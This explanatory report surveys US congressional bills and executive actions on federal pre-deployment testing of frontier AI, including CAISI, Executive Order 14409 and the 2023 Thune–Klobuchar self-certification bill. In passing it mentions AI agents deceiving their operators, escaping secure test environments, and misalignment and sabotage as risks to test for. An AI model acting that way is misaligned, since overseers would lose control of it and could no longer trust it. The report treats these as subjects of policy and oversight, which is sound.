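# US congressional bills to require federal evaluation of advanced AI

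## What a federal testing mandate for AI would change

No US federal statute requires a company to test a new AI model before releasing it. As of early December 2026, the government evaluates some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but only by agreement with the companies that build them. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed bills that would make some part of this arrangement a legal duty, though the bills differ widely in what they would require. The mildest would have a developer test its own system and sign a declaration, while the strictest would bar anyone outside the company from using a model until an agency had approved it.

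### What the tests involve

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone outside the developer can use it. In 2026, the ability that most worried American officials was finding and exploiting flaws in software. To test for it, testers put a program with a security hole on an isolated computer and give the model the tools a human security researcher would use. They ask the model to find the hole and then write an exploit, code that uses the hole to steal data or take over the machine. Scoring is easy because the exploit either works or fails. The testers repeat this with many programs, from textbook exercises to well-defended commercial software, and compare the model's score with those of earlier models and human specialists.

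Test scores are harder to interpret. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another day of computing time, so the score only establishes a minimum. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Testers therefore like to have a version without these safeguards.

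Red-teaming, by contrast, is usually done with the model's safeguards on. Experts try to get past them or to make the model do harm in some other way. Testing a model without safeguards measures how much damage a malicious user could do with it, while red-teaming measures how much work that would take.

The timing of a test matters because some releases are irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after publishing its weights (the numbers learned in training), because whoever holds them can run and alter the model. The developer's own staff often start using a model well before either kind of release, so a test tied to the release date comes too late to cover that use.

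### CAISI and testing by agreement

The government's main point of contact for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Carvao writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the administration spent a year dismantling its predecessor's safety policy, then corrected course under national security pressure and was rebuilding a version of early model testing by May 2026. According to the personal blog of stephenvantran (2026), the government renegotiated its testing agreements with developers at the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and developers send CAISI variants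 of their models with the safeguards removed.

By October 2026 the agency had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The older abbreviation is still common.

CAISI has no statute of its own, so the Great American AI Act, a House proposal of June 2026, includes a section to establish it formally, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can reorganise the agency at will, and its independence from the White House depends on who holds office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House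 and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had already invited to co-manage the agency. The next month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked agency officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials. If they are right, the agency that many bills would have evaluate AI models already answers in part to the president's staff.

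CAISI also has no power to demand a model. A developer that turns down its request for access breaks no law.

### Executive Order 14409

The closest thing to a federal testing policy is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), he had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back over concerns about American competitiveness. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defending computer networks, and section 3 covers testing.

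That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the government. These partners get the model before any public release.

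The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it does not measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. Section 3(c) rules out the reading industry feared most by stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

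The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would begin using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

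### How voluntary the present system is

Section 3(c) limits only section 3 and left the government's other powers alone. Within two weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had unveiled only days before. Anthropic took both offline to comply, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. Officials had been uneasy since the spring, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws.

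On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to administration-approved customers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The same day, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

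Whether this amounts to approval before release is disputed. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Since then the administration has returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord on safety practices, and in December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

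The executive order was voluntary, but the government could still restrict a model in June 2026. To do so, it had to use a law meant for something else. When Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill to require shutdown mechanisms in AI systems, it complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Developers also had reason to complain, because the testing framework did not yet exist and no company could look up which abilities would trigger a restriction or what it had to show to get one lifted.

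A statute could settle those points in advance by defining which models it covers, naming the tester, and giving developers a way to appeal. It would also bind companies that prefer not to cooperate and outlast the administration that signed it. The practical effect would depend on which kind of mandate Congress chose.

### Four meanings of "mandatory"

The lightest mandate is a *duty to certify*. The developer tests its own system and declares that it meets a standard. American carmakers already certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules, and the government checks afterwards. The weakness is that the company with the most to gain from a pass also judges the results. But the government needs few testers of its own, and no release has to wait in a queue.

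Under a *duty to give access*, the developer must give the government its model for testing. This is roughly what section 3 of the executive order would require if it were not voluntary. The government learns about the model in advance and can prepare its defences, but the developer still decides whether to release it, whatever the test results.

A *duty to be assessed* goes further, because the developer must undergo an evaluation by an agency or a licensed outside body, and handing over a copy is not enough. It resembles the financial audit that every listed company must buy from an outside accounting firm. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 takes this approach. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that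 the government would license to assess how developers handle risk.

Mandatory testing would not necessarily prevent the release of a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the July FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, arguing that it left the decision to release a seriously dangerous model with the developer.

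The strictest kind of testing mandate is *approval before release*, under which a developer may not deploy a model until an agency has judged it acceptable. New medicines need this kind of approval, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, made the comparison in May 2026. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues for this kind of vetting, with CAISI acting as a filter that catches unsafe models and lets safer ones through. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would create a full licensing regime. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes that regime as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does.

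Some bills combine these duties, and a bill can let the government block a release without requiring companies to get approval first. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before deployment, and the commerce secretary could stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. If the agency does nothing, a company can release its model under a pure veto but not under a licensing rule.

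### How a bill becomes law

To become law, any of these proposals must pass both chambers of Congress in identical form. A member of the House or Senate first introduces the bill. A discussion draft, which members circulate for comment, has not yet been introduced. After introduction, the chamber refers the bill to a committee, and most bills go no further. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September, far more than the committees could take up.

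If the committee's chair wants to advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The leadership then decides whether the bill gets a vote there. The House Science Committee held a markup in June 2026 on a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

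A bill normally needs only a simple majority to pass the House. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can prevent this by objecting. Otherwise, 60 of the 100 senators must usually vote to end debate before the bill can pass by simple majority, so a testing mandate will almost always need votes from both parties. The other chamber must then pass the same text, or the two must negotiate a common version. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. Sponsors short of time often try to attach their text to a bill that Congress is bound to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

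Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends. The first testing bills expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, so the proposals of December 2026 have about a month to pass. After that, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start over in a Congress that Democrats will control.

### The main bills by date

- November 2023: the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, with self-certification for "critical-impact" systems and only transparency reports for "high-impact" ones.
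- April 2024 onwards: the Future of AI Innovation Act and later bills to put voluntary federal testing on a permanent footing.
- December 2024: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, with a review office in the Commerce Department.
- September 2025: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, with compulsory testing at the Energy Department.
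- 2026: two bills that would give the NSA models before their release.
- June and July 2026: the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft, and then the FRONTIER Act, both from Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
- September 2026: Senate proposals for a safety board and for a duty of care, a legal obligation on developers to take reasonable precautions.
- By early December 2026: Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

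## The 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill: companies certify their own critical-impact systems

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) on 15 November 2023. The bill is the clearest example of a duty to certify, because the Commerce Department would write the standards and companies would certify their own AI systems against them.

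That duty applied only to what the bill called "critical-impact" systems. Under a lighter rule, a company running a "high-impact" system had to send Commerce a report on the system's design and safety plans before deployment and every year afterwards.

In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the bill's entire text with a revised version, which appears in Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). The revision kept the bill's structure, but new wording in several places significantly changed who would have to certify.

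### Definitions based on use

Both definitions leave out systems that serve only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Beyond that, a system was critical-impact under the 2023 text if someone used it, or intended to use it, "to make decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on" one of these areas:

- the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, by identification systems without people's consent
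- "the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure", or of infrastructure in space
- criminal justice

The use also had to pose a "significant risk" to safety or to constitutional rights.

The bill defined a high-impact system as one "specifically developed with the intended purpose of making decisions" that significantly affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The same significant-risk condition applied. Software that screens job applicants is a typical example.

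Neither definition mentions a model's size, its abilities or the computing power used to train it, though later bills often use a compute threshold. A small program that runs a water plant could therefore be critical-impact, and even the largest language model might fall into neither category.

Under the 2023 text, a risk counted as significant only if the harm to individuals was severe, intense, long-lasting and highly probable. Read literally, that excludes an unlikely disaster, however severe, which is the kind of risk that most worries people who study frontier models. Under the 2024 version, either a risk of severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm was enough.

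### From a standard to a certificate

The commerce secretary would write the standards for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" (TEVV). The term covers performance tests as well as data quality, monitoring after deployment and incident handling.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to set up an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and other non-profits. The committee would review each proposed standard and recommend whether to issue it. Within a year, the secretary would also have to produce a three-year plan for certification. (*Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), from Senator John Thune's office, calls it a five-year plan, but both versions of the bill say three.) The plan would outline the proposed standards, their timing, and how Commerce would decide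 whether a standard was needed or duplicated an international one.

Commerce could not issue a standard until it had sent this plan to Congress and the advisory committee. It then had to take public comments, and a new standard would normally take effect between 180 days and a year after it was issued. The bill set no deadline for the first standard. If Commerce used its full year for the plan, certification could hardly have begun within a year and a half of enactment, and might have begun much later.

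Once a standard applied, the company had to certify to the secretary that its system complied. It could not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it had constructive knowledge that the certificate was materially false or misleading. Constructive knowledge means what a careful company would have known, so avoiding the evidence would not protect it.

Separately from the certificate, the company had to carry out a risk management assessment at least 30 days before releasing the system publicly, and update it at least every two years. The assessment described how the company tested the system and managed its risks. The company had to send Commerce a report on the assessment within 90 days of completing it, so it could finish the assessment 30 days before release and file the report 60 days after. The secretary could ask for more information but could not keep a system off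 the market on the basis of the report.

Once a standard covered part of the assessment, the company also no longer had to answer Commerce's requests for information about that part. The company could withhold trade secrets and confidential business information at any time.

### Penalties for a false or missing certificate

If Commerce learned that a system did not comply, it had to notify the company and order it to fix the problem. The company then had ten days to report what was wrong, how it was discovered and what the company was doing about it. A company that discovered a failure itself had to notify Commerce and file the same report.

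If the fix was inadequate, the secretary could impose a civil penalty for each violation. The penalty was the greater of "an amount not to exceed $300,000" and twice the value of the transaction on which the violation was based. The 2024 version replaced the value of the transaction with the value of the AI product.

The secretary could prohibit a company from deploying a critical-impact system if the company intentionally broke the law. The attorney general could also, at the secretary's request, ask a federal court to halt a violation of the certification rules. Both powers depended on a breach of the law, so a company that honestly reported a serious danger no standard addressed could still release its system.

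The 2023 text gave Commerce no express power to investigate, so the department would have relied largely on companies' own reports, complaints and accidents to learn of problems. The 2024 version added that power and required Commerce's plan to include "a mechanism for determining compliance". This could have meant outside checks, but the bill did not mandate them.

### An example: software that runs a power grid

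Suppose a firm builds an AI system that switches lines on a regional power grid and decides which districts lose electricity in a shortage. A utility pays $5 million for it, and the firm operates it for the utility.

The system helps run critical infrastructure, and a bad decision during a cold spell could kill people. Under the 2023 text, the firm might still argue that such a failure was too unlikely to count as a significant risk. The 2024 version would probably have ruled out that argument. It also named electrical infrastructure specifically, if the homeland security secretary had determined that it was critical.

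The duties fall on the "deployer", the organisation that uses or operates the system, which here is the firm. If the utility ran the software itself, the 2023 text does not make clear which of them would have to certify. Under the 2024 version, a utility that used the firm's certified product unchanged would be an end user with no duty to certify, but one that retrained the system on its own data would also become a deployer.

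The firm plans to start the system on 1 June. It must complete its risk assessment by 2 May, and its report may reach Commerce as late as 31 July, when the system has been running for two months. Even this schedule depends on the 2024 wording, because the 2023 text counted back from the day a system became "publicly available", and a grid controller built for one customer arguably never becomes publicly available.

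Suppose Commerce has issued a standard under which such a system must hand control to a human operator within two seconds of losing its sensor data. The firm runs the test, passes and sends in its certificate, and no official repeats the test. If the firm later finds that the handover sometimes takes ten seconds, it must tell Commerce and repair the fault. If it does neither, the penalty could reach $10 million, twice the value of the contract. If the firm knew about the delay when it signed the certificate, Commerce could also ban it from deploying the system.

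### What the bill would miss in a general-purpose model

By contrast, a developer might release a general-purpose model for writing, research and programming that is also very good at finding flaws in the software that controls power grids. The model could do more damage to the grid than the firm's switching software, but its developer would have nothing to certify, because nobody built or sold it to run infrastructure. If a criminal used the model to attack a utility, the bill's duties would, absurdly, fall on the criminal as the deployer.

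If the grid firm built its product on the model under a contract or licence, the developer would have to give the firm an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, its known capabilities and risks, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. The 2024 version extended this to "reasonably foreseeable" capabilities and risks. But the developer would not have to test the model for dangerous abilities or submit anything to the government before release.

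The only sign of a broader scope in the 2023 text is a requirement that a risk assessment describe the critical-impact system "or critical-impact foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products). The text never defines this phrase, and the 2024 version removes it.

### The argument over self-certification

Thune wanted rules that would protect consumers and "limit government intervention", according to a statement from his office. Self-certification suits that aim because no release has to wait for an agency. It also needs few government testers, which mattered in November 2023, when the AI Safety Institute had barely started.

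The software industry's trade group BSA favoured a similar approach. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reported that BSA's policy chief, Aaron Cooper, urged Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI and called this "workable".

Self-certification would reduce the need for government expertise less than it seems to, though. Commerce would still have to write objective standards for grid control, face recognition and criminal justice, and writing them may be harder than checking whether a given product meets them.

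The main argument against self-certification is that a company judges its own systems, and two of the bill's cosponsors were already promoting an alternative. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito had introduced the VET AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for certifying outside evaluators. These evaluators would provide "independent external assurance" of companies' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Ilona Cohen of the cybersecurity firm HackerOne praised the VET AI Act to Nextgov as a way to deal with vulnerabilities "before they impact society". HackerOne sells outside security testing, so it had a commercial interest. Neither Cohen nor the two senators presented the VET AI Act as a criticism of S. 3312, and the two bills could have worked together, with an outside evaluator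 checking the tests behind a company's certificate.

Defenders of self-certification can point out that a false certificate is illegal and expensive, which helps deter outright fraud but does less to prevent weak testing. A company that tests a system lightly finds fewer problems and can then sign in good faith. The Commerce Department could use the "reasonable care" clause against the worst cases, if it found out about them. The government can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, but it cannot easily obtain and test a grid controller made for a single utility, especially when the maker may withhold confidential information.

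Some safety advocates accepted the compromise. The Center for AI Policy commended the committee in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) for approving S. 3312 and the VET AI Act together.

### The committee vote and the end of the bill

At the committee markup on 31 July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican, objected that S. 3312 was the only AI bill on the agenda with mandatory standards and certifications, Forbes reported. He argued that such rules would hold the United States back against China and protect giant companies that could afford to comply.

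Cruz offered an amendment that would have limited enforcement to critical-impact systems and left self-certification for those systems in place. He said that without it, a local bank, hospital or college that adopted AI would have the Commerce Department as an extra regulator. Thune replied that the revised bill already exempted organisations that followed comparable rules from another federal agency, and that the rest only had to file a transparency report. He called the bill a "light-touch approach" and a better alternative to President Biden's executive order on AI. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote.

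Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, then responded to a proposed rule on AI in political advertising by trying to add a ban on Federal Communications Commission controls on political speech. The amendment failed 14 to 12. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no tally of who was for and against.

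Thune asked the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for a full Senate vote as soon as possible. But the committee did not formally report the bill until 18 December, and did so without a written report, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). The U.S. Senate's official print of the reported bill (2024) lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. The bill expired with the 118th Congress 16 days after the committee reported it, without a floor vote. Thune and Klobuchar later returned to the subject in talks with Cruz.

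## Bills to make voluntary federal testing permanent

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act at the same markup as the Thune–Klobuchar bill. The act would have written the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's name until 2025) into law and kept its testing voluntary, placing no testing duties on AI companies. It died too, but members of both parties have since reintroduced versions of it in both chambers, and a House committee approved one in June 2026 with no votes against.

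### Why an existing office would need a statute

Unless a statute establishes CAISI, a commerce secretary can reorganise or even close it without asking Congress. MeriTalk, reporting on Obernolte's plan to put the centre into statute, noted that its mission statement had changed along with its name.

CAISI's budget is not secure either. Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. That wording sets a maximum but no minimum. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

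A statute would protect the centre's existence better than it would protect its budget. An administration would need Congress to change the law before it could abolish an office the law requires. But where these bills mention money, they only authorise it. Congress would decide in a later spending bill whether to provide the full amount, less, or nothing.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 18 April 2024. The committee's version gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 90 days to establish the institute. Its mission was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It could assess systems itself, but only with public information or information that companies chose to provide. It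 would also catalogue existing tests, check whether they worked, and develop ways to detect AI-generated content.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thought this too indirect. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), it argued that the federal institute needed the capacity to run tests directly, rather than "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on test environments. The bill allowed the federal institute to hire 30 technical experts through a special authority lasting until 2035, but authorised no specific sum for it.

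The bill explicitly gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority. If a company marked material as confidential, only the company and the federal institute could see it. The Future of Life Institute accepted that voluntary access required some secrecy, but wanted an exception for the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Without one, the federal institute might have learned of a dangerous ability from a company's files and been unable to show those files to the officials responsible for defending against it.

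Cruz also secured an amendment to stop federal agencies from promoting certain ideas about AI, such as the view that developers should design it to be equitable. The committee formally reported the bill on 18 December 2024, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The bill expired without a floor vote.

### What a testbed is

The bill's other main proposal was a testbed programme, which NIST's head and the energy secretary would set up within a year. The bill defined a testbed as a "facility or mechanism" equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". This can be a laboratory full of machines or a simulated environment on a server. Replicability is especially important because testers cannot compare models' scores unless they can reset the testbed and give each model the same task.

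A testbed for cyber abilities might be a copy of a company's computer network, disconnected from the internet and seeded with known weaknesses. Testers would give an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) an ordinary employee's login and tell it to reach the payroll database. They would record how far it got without human help, then restore the network and repeat the test with another model.

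The bill listed "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" first among its priorities, followed by weaknesses in the software used to build AI, then chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and dangers to infrastructure. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires checking its answers against classified information, so the bill allowed for classified testbeds at the Energy Department's national laboratories. It also required the programme to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because they might help someone create a pandemic.

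Companies that sold foundation models, or agents and robots built on them, could have volunteered their products for testing, but a company that expected an embarrassing result could have declined to take part. Cost was another weakness, because NIST would normally have had to pay the national laboratories for the use of their computers and staff. The programme would have ended after seven years.

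### The House bill of 2024

The House version came from Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with the Science Committee's chairman and its senior Democrat as cosponsors. The U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST if Congress funded it. The bill authorised $10 million for fiscal 2025 and no specific amount after that. It required the centre to support research on safety risks and examine how AI could threaten the economy or national security. The centre's activities "may include" evaluating AI systems' capabilities, so the bill allowed testing but didn't require it.

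This bill protected companies more than the Senate's did. It gave no agency new regulatory authority and required no company to share data. It also barred every federal, state, local and tribal agency from regulating a company using information that the company shared with NIST under the bill. The Future of Life Institute called this ban "highly risky" because it would apply even to information that revealed an urgent danger.

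A reasonable argument for the bar is that companies will share more if sharing cannot hurt them. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report their own mistakes are largely safe from penalties. But aviation regulators must also certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas the House bill offered AI companies protection without requiring comparable certification.

Some safety groups endorsed the bill despite the bar. The House Science Committee's page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 11 September 2024, two days after its introduction. Its chairman, Frank Lucas, told members that the nine bills before them "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to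 the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

### Testbeds and outside evaluators in other bills

Two narrower Senate bills covered parts of the same work. The TEST AI Act, from Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, would have improved coordination between NIST and other agencies on testbeds. The VET AI Act, from Senators Hickenlooper and Capito, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and for developers' internal checks. Evaluators might have examined training data quality or safeguards against harm. Neither bill would have required a developer to submit a model or hire an evaluator. Both cleared the Commerce Committee in July 2024 and then expired. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 included compulsory outside evaluation.

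The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), from Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly for the department to build AI for its own scientific and security work. The money would have paid for at least eight research centres at the national laboratories and 500 new researchers. The bill's "early-stage AI testbeds" were mainly for trying out new chips, software and algorithms.

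A separate programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks would have covered safety testing. The department would have drawn up a list of dangerous abilities, including designing nuclear weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against people's intentions. The programme would not have required companies to hand over their models. The bill expired at the end of the 118th Congress, but a 2025 proposal revived the idea of testing at the Energy Department and made it mandatory.

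### Obernolte's bill to codify CAISI

In the first half of 2026, lawmakers introduced three bills to make voluntary federal testing permanent. Young and Cantwell reintroduced theirs in February, and Lieu included a CAISI section in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in April. Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June, and it moved fastest, reaching markup within a week.

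The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version Obernolte brought to the markup, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days. The abbreviation stays the same, but "Security" replaces "Standards". The centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in classified settings where necessary. Companies based in a foreign adversary such as China could not sign these agreements, but the centre would still have to evaluate their systems. It could do so without their help if they had published the weights.

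The centre would also have to define, within 180 days, which systems it covers by identifying the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. The bill therefore has no compute threshold. The centre's director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

As in 2024, the centre would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill would again bar the use of companies' information to regulate them, but the bar is slightly narrower and covers only activities "related to such information". An earlier draft from the U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), had also stated that the bill gave no regulatory authority to any government body. The substitute dropped that sentence and a duty to publish standards, leaving the centre to help NIST's laboratories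 develop them.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would close about two months into fiscal year 2032.

### The markup of 25 June 2026

Funding was the main subject of the markup. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin suggested that funding should perhaps exceed even the amounts in the proposed amendments, but he did not want the authorisation to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure and withdrew the amendment, hoping to settle the amount before a floor vote.

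He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on "critical technical experts". The centre could hire up to 15 of these experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute called a cap of 30 "extremely restrictive". Ordinary government pay is far below what AI companies offer, so the cap could limit how many models the centre can test.

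The members adopted three other amendments by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Bill Foster of Illinois added AI agents to the subjects on which the centre would help develop voluntary standards. His text, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), describes systems that take "self-directed actions in service of a goal specified by the user". Valerie Foushee of North Carolina added research into explaining why a model produces a particular output. The third amendment came from George Whitesides of California.

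Foushee withdrew a more ambitious proposal, her other *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats that the centre must address. It would also have added evaluations of risks to children. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and sabotage means a model undermining the work it is supposed to do. The substitute lists only things people do to a model, such as stealing it, tampering with it or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The centre could still study misalignment under its general powers, but it would not have to. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, also withdrew an amendment.

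The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0, Modern Action reported. According to the committee's press release, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, the bill "preserves NIST's nonregulatory role".

### Cantwell's move towards compulsory testing

Cantwell took the same position in early 2026 as in 2024. On 26 February, she, Young and two other senators introduced the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which gives CAISI the old AI Safety Institute's mission almost word for word. The bill adds a hackathon to look for security flaws in AI systems and drops Cruz's amendment. It keeps testing voluntary and again gives NIST's director no new enforcement power. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, Cantwell praised the bill's "voluntary standards for AI".

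A month later, Cantwell wanted "a federal standard" that would give people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use", according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). At a hearing that year on AI and telecommunications, she argued that federal agencies and the national laboratories must lead the testing of frontier models. She had cyber, biological and nuclear specialists in mind, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

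On 7 October Cantwell released a six-point framework. NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering catastrophic risks such as loss of control and agents that escape from secure test environments. Covered models would need "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, and independent auditors would check compliance (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A committee aide suggested that government experts might test for weapons knowledge, while outside testers might look for agents that deceive their operators. Developers would also have to report safety incidents.

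The framework is meant to make testing compulsory, but it contains no legislative text, so it binds nobody. The aide said that the penalties, possibly civil or criminal, would be worked out when the framework became a bill. The framework also calls for "heightened review and oversight" of systems with dangerous capabilities, which could mean anything from extra paperwork to a ban on release. Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations on an AI bill when she released the framework, but Roll Call noted that she might return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate in the midterms.

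### A first step or a substitute?

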